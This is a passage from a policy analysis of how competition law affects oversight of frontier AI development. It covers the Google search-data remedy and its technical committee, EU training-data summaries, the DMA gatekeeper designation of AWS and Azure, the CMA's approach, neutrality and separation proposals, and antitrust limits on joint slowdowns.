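Google must supply the index and user data at marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of providing them. To qualify, a competitor must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security. It must also requalify every year.

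AI companies can apply for Google's search data. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta explains that chatbots threaten traditional search engines and that Google must not extend its dominance to chatbots. A competitor may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertisements or an AI product that answers general questions. This wording doesn't make clear whether a company may train a model on the data, so the answer may depend on the licence.

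In a commentary, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre that studies technology policy, warns that Mehta cut back the government's proposals so far that the data sharing may be ineffective. The institute estimates that Google's index is at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's.

A five-person technical committee monitors Google's compliance. The federal government, a group of states and Google each chose one member, and those three chose the other two. Members can't have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before they join, or work for either in the year after they leave.

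The committee can interview any Google employee, copy documents, enter buildings, and examine systems, source code and algorithms. Google pays the committee's costs, and the court can punish the company for failing to pay promptly. The committee has six years and doesn't need an invitation, whereas METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation.

The committee also monitors the companies that receive the data. If OpenAI or Anthropic qualified, the committee would audit that company's data security, so an order meant to help competition would also bring some outside oversight of Google's rivals.

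But the committee can't stop anything itself. It reports suspected breaches to the governments that brought the case, which can ask the court to act. Its members may not speak publicly about their work, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in another case. California and New York are among the plaintiffs, so their attorneys general will receive the reports, but they can't use them in court to enforce their states' AI laws. The committee exists to restore competition in search and has no instructions to look for dangerous models.

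Setting up the committee has been slow. Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026, but they could not start until they signed contracts on 30 March. PYMNTS reports that the government wanted full-time members with salaries comparable to those of senior Silicon Valley executives, and that Google disagreed. On 2 April the government asked Google for an interview with someone who knew its security standards. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), Google had not named that person to the government or the committee by 4 May. The government expected competitors to receive data no earlier than late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027. Mehta had allowed a year for this preparation, which uses up about a sixth of the order's term.

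The committee also needs competitors to trust it. An applicant has to describe its business plans, and Google wanted its outside lawyers to see some of this. In a May court filing, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) argued that the remedies would succeed only if companies could safely confide in the committee. Google's argument was also reasonable, because it is entitled to challenge the committee's recommendations and can't easily do so without seeing the evidence. *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (May, 2026) reports that Mehta said in June that Google deserved more information about the committee. A safety inspector who relied on one developer's evidence about another would face the same dispute.

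Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, which would remove the basis for both the committee and the data sharing. The federal government wants to end Google's payments to Apple and others for search traffic, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

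Google also asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing until the appeal is over, arguing that it could never recover its trade secrets once competitors had them, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). This argument is stronger for data than for computing power, which an owner can take back. Mehta refused in May because nobody yet knew who would receive the data or what safeguards would apply, as MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports. But the government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again, according to MLex (2026).

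Google is fighting a similar duty to share search data in Europe under the Digital Markets Act. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes Google's complaint that it would have to share private searches "without sufficient anonymization". Google has a commercial reason to say this, but the risk is real, because people type their illnesses and home addresses into search engines. Removing those details protects users but makes the data less useful to competitors.

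### The European summary of training content

The EU AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train it. The duty applies whether the developer bought the data, collected it from the web or already owned it. It has covered new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

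In the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and the internet domains that supplied the most text. They also state whether they used licensed material, data from their own users or synthetic data, which AI models generate. A publisher can look for its website in the list of domains and compare the result with its server's record of visits from the developer's crawler, the program that copies web pages. A developer that leaves out a large source therefore risks being exposed by the source's owner.

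Outsiders can't check the rest of the summary as easily. The template doesn't require a list of every document or much detail about private licences. A summary might correctly state that a developer used data from its coding tool without revealing which customers' sessions it used or whether those customers had agreed. The duty also doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company. Scale's records could show what a developer bought for such a model, but there would be no public summary.

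### Data that no supplier sees

A growing share of training data may come from a developer's own models and users. One model can write thousands of programming problems and another can attempt them, while ordinary software tests the answers. The developer then trains its next model on the successful attempts, without involving a labelling firm or publisher at any stage.

Producing this data uses electricity, unlike copying it, but the amount is too small for an outsider to notice. Generating one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter that the model uses, where a parameter is one of its weights. If the model uses 100 billion parameters, a trillion tokens require:

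**2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 2 × 10²³ operations**

This is one five-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, at the speed and utilisation of the earlier examples, would finish in about 83 minutes. At a quarter of that efficiency, it would still take less than six hours. A cloud company would see only a short period of inference, and could not tell it apart from answering customers' questions.

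Users can see their own conversations, but not which ones the developer keeps for training. Courts can order developers to disclose more. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. But lawyers first had to bring a case and persuade a judge that the records were relevant, whereas a safety regulator would need to know about a problem early enough to prevent it.

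The answers to the four questions therefore depend on where the data comes from and whether an outsider has a right to inspect it.

| Question | Data from an outside firm | Data from a developer's own users and models | Google's search data under the court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see? | The supplier and its workers | The developer; users see only their own part | Google, the committee and, after safeguards, qualified competitors |
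| Who can check? | An investigator who can compare both firms' records | A court or regulator with a right to the developer's records | The committee, using Google's systems and code |
| Who can stop? | The supplier, for future deliveries only | Courts and data protection authorities, within their powers | The court, on the governments' request |
| Whose interest does the power serve? | The supplier's and its owners' | The public's, as far as the law protects privacy or copyright | The public's interest in competitive search |

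A safety regulator could adapt the committee's powers to data that has no outside supplier. The law could require developers to keep a register of the source of every training dataset, including which model generated it or which product collected it. Inspectors could then pick datasets at random, trace them through the company's systems and interview the engineers who prepared them. They would also need to examine the files that the developer's training jobs had read, to catch any dataset left out of the register.

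## Amazon and Microsoft: competition rules for the clouds

The European Commission can impose duties on a large platform without proving that it broke the law, whereas the committee that inspects Google's search data exists because a court found that Google had. On 8 December 2026 the Commission used this power on cloud computing for the first time, designating Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure under the Digital Markets Act. A company designated this way is called a gatekeeper, because it controls an important gateway between businesses and their customers. It must follow a fixed list of rules about how it treats both.

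The rules are meant to keep markets open and were not written with dangerous AI models in mind. Some would still help a safety regulator, because they affect what customers tell a cloud company and who can obtain its records.

### How the clouds became gatekeepers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) normally identifies gatekeepers by size. A company qualifies if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Counting users works better for a social network than for a cloud, because someone who books a hotel on a website that runs on AWS may never have heard of AWS.

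Neither cloud met the thresholds, according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). The Commission therefore used a second route, which lets it designate a company after weighing features such as its scale, its control over data and the cost to customers of leaving. The Act lists vertical integration as one of these features because it may let a company subsidise one business from another or combine their data.

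On 18 November 2025, the European Commission announced one investigation into Amazon's cloud and another into Microsoft's (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Kitson (2026) explains in *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* that Dutch competition officials joined the investigating team, although only the Commission can enforce the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The companies received the Commission's preliminary view on 25 June 2026 and its decision in December, about three weeks after the 12-month target.

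AI was secondary in the Commission's reasoning. In June the Commission wrote that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that both clouds appeared to keep much of the extra demand that AI created. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives more weight to older advantages, including nearly two decades of market leadership and proprietary features that make it hard to switch. It adds that large investments in AI reinforce these advantages. On this reasoning, a partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic matters because it attracts cloud customers, regardless of what the partner's models can do.

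Both companies objected. Amazon had argued in June that customers already had plenty of choice, that the EU's Data Act already regulated clouds, and that a second set of rules would deter investment, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. AWS later called the decision "wrong on the facts and the law" and said it would appeal. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring Google's growing power, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services* reports.

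Amazon's point about overlap has some merit, since the Data Act also aims to make switching cloud providers easier. Microsoft's complaint matters more for oversight. The new cloud duties do not apply to Google, which is already a gatekeeper for other services, even though it is the most integrated of the three and its cloud business is growing fast. The Commission must check at least once a year whether more companies qualify, so this gap may be temporary.

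### What the duties change for AI developers

Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply. The duty that matters most to AI developers bars a gatekeeper from using a business customer's non-public data to compete with that customer, including anything it can infer from the customer's activity. For example, if a developer doubles its use of accelerators before a launch, Amazon may not use that knowledge to plan its own models.

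This ban resembles the firewall Nvidia offered around Arm, and it would give developers less reason to hide their plans. It covers only competitive use, so the cloud company could still use the data to look for stolen accounts or report a dangerous training run. But it would be as hard to enforce as Nvidia's firewall, because a product manager who has seen a rival's figures can't forget them.

A gatekeeper must also give each business customer, and anyone the customer authorises, free and continuous access to the data generated by the customer's use of the service. A developer could therefore authorise an auditor to collect its accelerator records directly from AWS, and the auditor could check the developer's report against them without relying on the developer's copy. A safety law could make this authorisation compulsory. Illinois's audits would be more reliable if auditors had a right to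 these records.

The Act also requires gatekeepers to let rival services work with the same hardware and software features that their own services use. A company that sells tools for running AI models on AWS might be able to demand the same access to Trainium chip features that Amazon's own tools have. This requirement does not entitle anyone to a particular number of chips, and during a shortage Amazon could still serve its own model developers first.

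The Act's strongest access rule requires gatekeepers to offer business customers fair and non-discriminatory conditions for app stores, search engines and social networks, but not for cloud services. The Commission can extend such a duty from one kind of service to another after an investigation. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*, it opened a third investigation in November 2025 into whether the Act suits cloud services, covering barriers to interoperability, restricted access to data, bundling and one-sided contracts. The Commission's report is due by 18 May 2027, three weeks before Amazon and Microsoft have to comply with the Act.

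| Duty | Effect on competition | Bearing on safety oversight |
|---|---|---|
| No use of customers' data to compete with them | Protects developers from a supplier that is also a rival | Helps, because developers have less reason to hide their plans |
| Access to usage data for customers and those they authorise | Makes it easier to compare and change providers | Helps, because an auditor could get records from the cloud company |
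| Easier switching and interoperability | Weakens the cloud company's hold on its customers | Mixed: less commercial pressure on developers, but more scattered records |
| No contract may stop customers reporting the gatekeeper's breaches of law | Protects customers that complain | Helps a little, but covers only breaches by the gatekeeper |
| Notice of planned takeovers in the digital sector | Warns officials of mergers | Slight, because a minority stake without control does not count |
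| Independent audit of how the gatekeeper profiles consumers | Exposes an advantage in data | None |

The duty to report takeovers would not have covered Microsoft's stake in OpenAI if the Commission had agreed with Britain's CMA that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft already had this duty before December because they were gatekeepers for other services.

Developers in Europe will benefit most, because the Act protects business users established in the EU. It clearly covers Mistral, a French developer. It also covers European subsidiaries of American developers, but a contract between an American parent company and AWS for machines in the United States may fall outside it.

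### Inspectors with the wrong mandate

Each gatekeeper must send the Commission a detailed compliance report within six months of designation, publish a summary and update both every year. The Commission can demand data, algorithms and information about testing, order a company to preserve documents, and bring in outside experts. Its inspectors can enter buildings, copy records, seal rooms and require staff to explain how a computer system works.

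A gatekeeper that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or up to 20% for a repeated offence. For Microsoft, 10% of 2024 revenue would be about $24.5 billion, while the maximum penalty for a first violation of New York's AI safety law is $1 million.

A safety regulator with these powers could answer many questions that billing records leave open. But the Commission may use information it collects under the Act only for the Act's purposes. If inspectors checking whether AWS favours Amazon's own models found records of an undeclared frontier training run, they could use the records to decide whether Amazon had treated its customers unfairly, but not to open a safety case.

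This restriction is awkward because the Commission also supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Under that law, it requests information from the model's developer, not the developer's cloud supplier. The Commission can question cloud providers about competition, but it may not use their answers to check what developers tell it about safety.

European lawmakers could fix this with a short amendment. The Digital Markets Act already lets officials use takeover notices in merger cases and audits of consumer profiling in data protection cases. A similar exception could let them use cloud records to enforce the AI Act. Cloud customers would object that records collected to protect them could become evidence against them, so the exception would need limits, such as covering only training runs above a set size.

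### Computing power that no customer rents

The Act applies to services that a gatekeeper provides or offers to users, so a company that supplies computing power only to itself has no cloud duties. The rules therefore do not cover Meta's data centres or the machines that SpaceX reserves for Grok. They also would not cover a data centre that OpenAI built for its own use.

Amazon's and Microsoft's internal use is a partial exception. To check whether AWS gives outsiders the same access to hardware features as its own services, the Commission may need to examine what those services get. It would then learn something about how Amazon's teams use the machines, though probably not the size of each training run.

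Like the *Android Auto* judgment, this boundary may encourage companies to keep their infrastructure closed to other firms. A developer that rents out its spare accelerators could one day face a gatekeeper's duties, which it would avoid by leaving them idle. However, few developers would give up billions of dollars in rent for that reason alone.

### Britain regulates the software first

Britain reached a similar view of the cloud market but has so far acted differently. In July 2025, after an investigation of almost two years, the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft both had market power in cloud services. Its *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status in the cloud. Strategic market status is Britain's counterpart to gatekeeper status, but the CMA writes rules for each company instead of applying a fixed list.

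The CMA has not followed that recommendation. In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft announced voluntary changes to give British cloud customers more choice. In May the CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, and on 16 October it proposed strategic market status for that software, not for Azure. The same day, the CMA said in *Business software and cloud services* (2026) that Amazon and Microsoft could do more than they had volunteered. In November it began collecting evidence on two technical obstacles to switching: the software that controls who may use a system, and Kubernetes, a widely used program for running applications across many machines.

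There is a reasonable case for starting with the software, because Microsoft can promote its Copilot assistant to millions of office workers who already use its programs, and software licences also affect which cloud a business chooses. Voluntary changes can take effect sooner than an order that a company fights in court. But Amazon and Microsoft chose which changes to offer, and the CMA cannot fine them for breaking a promise, though it could fine them for breaking a formal rule.

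The British choice offers less for oversight of AI development than the European one. Rules on business software would apply to the last stage of the supply chain, where finished models reach office workers, and regulators would learn little from them about the accelerators that trained those models. Britain's main source of safety information remains its AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' cooperation.

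### Compute neutrality

Slawson proposes a further step, which he calls compute neutrality. A cloud company would have to sell computing power as if its only goal were profit from its cloud business, and could not favour its own models or a partner's.

Under his plan, American law could hold a dominant supplier liable for refusing a new customer, not just for dropping an existing one. Courts would no longer excuse a refusal whenever the supplier could offer some conceivable business reason. Clear and convincing evidence that it wanted to harm rivals would be enough, even if it also had other motives. Authorities would review a supplier's minority stake in a developer much as they review a merger. The plan would also limit the length of contracts that exchange computing power for something other than money, such as exclusive use of a model. If all this failed, a national corporation could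 design and make chips and sell them on condition that buyers treated AI developers neutrally.

The main difficulty, as Slawson acknowledges, is judging how an integrated company uses its own machines. It pays no price to use them, but it gives up the income it could have earned by renting them out. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 accelerators would earn $432 million in 90 days. If the company instead uses them to train a model that brings in an extra $500 million, keeping them was good business. If the model brings in only $50 million, the company has given up $382 million, either to deny its rivals computing capacity or because the experiment failed.

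Slawson would therefore require AI companies to tell regulators how much compute they used in training and how their models performed in tests. If a dominant supplier kept adding compute to a model that had stopped improving while rationing what it supplied to rivals, investigators would have reason to read its internal documents. This signal is weaker than it looks, because research often fails and a company may spend months on experiments that improve only its next model.

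The disclosure rule is still the part of the plan that would help safety most. It would require developers that own their computing power to disclose much the same information a safety regulator would want. Slawson would allow the authorities to keep this information confidential. But he proposes the rule for antitrust enforcers, so a safety regulator would need its own right to see the figures and a way to check them.

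Other parts of the plan conflict with safety. A perfectly neutral supplier serves anyone who can pay, including a developer with poor security and no safety tests. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to refuse customers that break safety rules. The two plans are compatible only if the law specifies which safety grounds justify a refusal. Otherwise a cloud company that turned away a careless developer would risk a lawsuit, and one that wanted to harm a rival would use safety as a pretext for refusing service.

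The Digital Markets Act's exemption procedure could serve as a model. A gatekeeper can ask the Commission to exempt it from a duty on grounds of public security. The Commission has three months to decide and can suspend the duty provisionally in an urgent case. This lets a public body that gains nothing from the refusal make the decision, but a dangerous training run could finish within three months.

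### Neutral inference

Besanson's proposed neutrality rules apply one stage further down the supply chain, where a developer sells access to a finished model. Neutral inference would require a provider to serve rival applications as well as it serves its own, because the profits from its own application may give it a reason to slow the rival ones down.

Equal treatment is hard to define. A provider may reasonably charge more for faster answers, and may design its application and model together in ways that no outside application can match. It could also comply by making its own service worse, which would help nobody. Restricted releases such as Claude Mythos Preview would need an exception.

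Besanson's tests for such discrimination compare a provider's application with its API. These tests would also help safety evaluators, who often test a model through an API and so need to know whether the public is using the same model. But they can't detect anything about a model that the company uses only internally.

### Would a separated cloud watch more closely?

Neutrality rules leave the cloud and the models under one owner and try to control how that owner behaves. Structural separation would put them under different owners, as the AT&T settlement did with local and long-distance telephone service. Heim and colleagues have suggested requiring compute providers to be independent of the developers they serve.

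The financial case for separation is strong if the cloud company also gives up its shares in developers. In the earlier example of a 30-day suspension of OpenAI, about four-fifths of Microsoft's potential loss was in the value of its stake, which a separate Azure without that stake would avoid. But Azure would be smaller than Microsoft, so OpenAI's payments would make up a larger share of its revenue, and losing them would hurt it more.

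| Question | AWS and Azure as gatekeepers | A separated cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see? | Amazon and Microsoft see how customers use the machines, but customers may hide their plans from a rival | The cloud company, which customers would have less reason to distrust |
| Who can check? | Auditors whom the developer authorises; the Commission, for competition purposes only | A regulator with the right to compare the cloud's records with the developer's |
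| Who can stop? | The cloud company, within its contracts | The cloud company, within its contracts |
| Whose interest does the power serve? | The cloud company's, as supplier, investor and competitor | The cloud company's, as a supplier that wants its rent |

A separated cloud provider would have fewer reasons to overlook a danger, but separation alone would not give it a reason to look for one. It would compete for customers on price, speed and privacy, and could lose business if it asked awkward questions that its rivals did not. Banks have always been separate from most of their customers, and governments still had to order them to report suspicious payments. If a separated cloud provider had a similar duty, it would watch for dangers better than Amazon or Microsoft does today. Otherwise, it would mainly be a fairer and perhaps cheaper supplier.

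A separation rule that barred cloud companies from developing models would apply to Amazon, Microsoft and Google but not to Meta, which uses its data centres itself. Google could comply by closing its cloud business and keeping all its accelerators for Gemini, which would leave outsiders with fewer records than before. The rule would have to stop developers from owning large data centres to create an outside record of every frontier training run. That would be far more intrusive and would undo investments that OpenAI and Anthropic have only just begun.

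Separation would also lose some of the efficiencies of integration. Moving model weights between more companies would give thieves more targets. The AT&T case took almost ten years, from the government's lawsuit in 1974 to the break-up in 1984, and AI could change several times in that period.

No authority is close to ordering a separation of this kind. The FTC is still investigating Microsoft. In Europe, the Commission can impose structural remedies if a gatekeeper systematically breaks its duties, which the Act presumes after three non-compliance findings in eight years. If the Commission relied on the new cloud duties alone, opened three cases in June 2027 and met all its 12-month targets, it could order a break-up around mid-2029. The order would also have to be necessary to enforce the Act, so a safety concern could not justify it.

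### When developers agree to slow down

Competition law can also hinder oversight when AI companies want to restrain one another. In 2026 AI companies asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together, because each feared that its rivals would overtake it if it paused alone. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", a reference to investors' slang for an advantage that keeps competitors away from a profitable business.

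In September 2026 plaintiffs brought an antitrust lawsuit against four developers, and TechSpot reported that public calls for a slowdown had helped to trigger it. Such calls are not enough to prove an illegal agreement. In *Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself suggest a conspiracy. Companies may also lobby the government together for a law that would slow them all down, but they run a legal risk if they promise each other to delay a model.

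If AI developers agreed to delay new models because competition made AI unsafe, their good intentions would be a poor defence under antitrust law. Engineers made a very similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). They had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

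European law permits more such agreements. In 1999 the Commission approved a deal in which washing-machine makers stopped selling their least efficient models, because the electricity savings outweighed the loss of choice. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. An agreement to stop selling AI models that failed a safety test would resemble the washing-machine deal, but if it also slowed research on better safeguards, it would be more like the diesel cartel.

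The administration has good reason to be suspicious. A joint delay would save each company the cost of its next training run and let it earn more from its existing models. If the agreement also capped the capabilities of newcomers, it would protect the companies that wrote it from competition. But if every exemption is rejected, each developer must choose between pausing alone and not pausing, and a law that slowed all of them might take years to pass.

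A narrow exemption could deal with much of this. A government agency would set the limit and its expiry date and publish the terms. The companies could share evidence that they were complying but could not discuss prices, customers or products. The agency could end the arrangement if it began to shut out new developers.

Someone would still have to check that everyone had slowed down, and the cloud companies are unusually well placed to help. Amazon supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could confirm to the agency that both had reduced their training on its machines, without showing either company the other's records. But Amazon also invests in both and develops its own models. If the agency were not in charge, the same exchange of information could help a cartel detect cheating. Amazon also could not see any training that the two companies had moved to data centres of their own.
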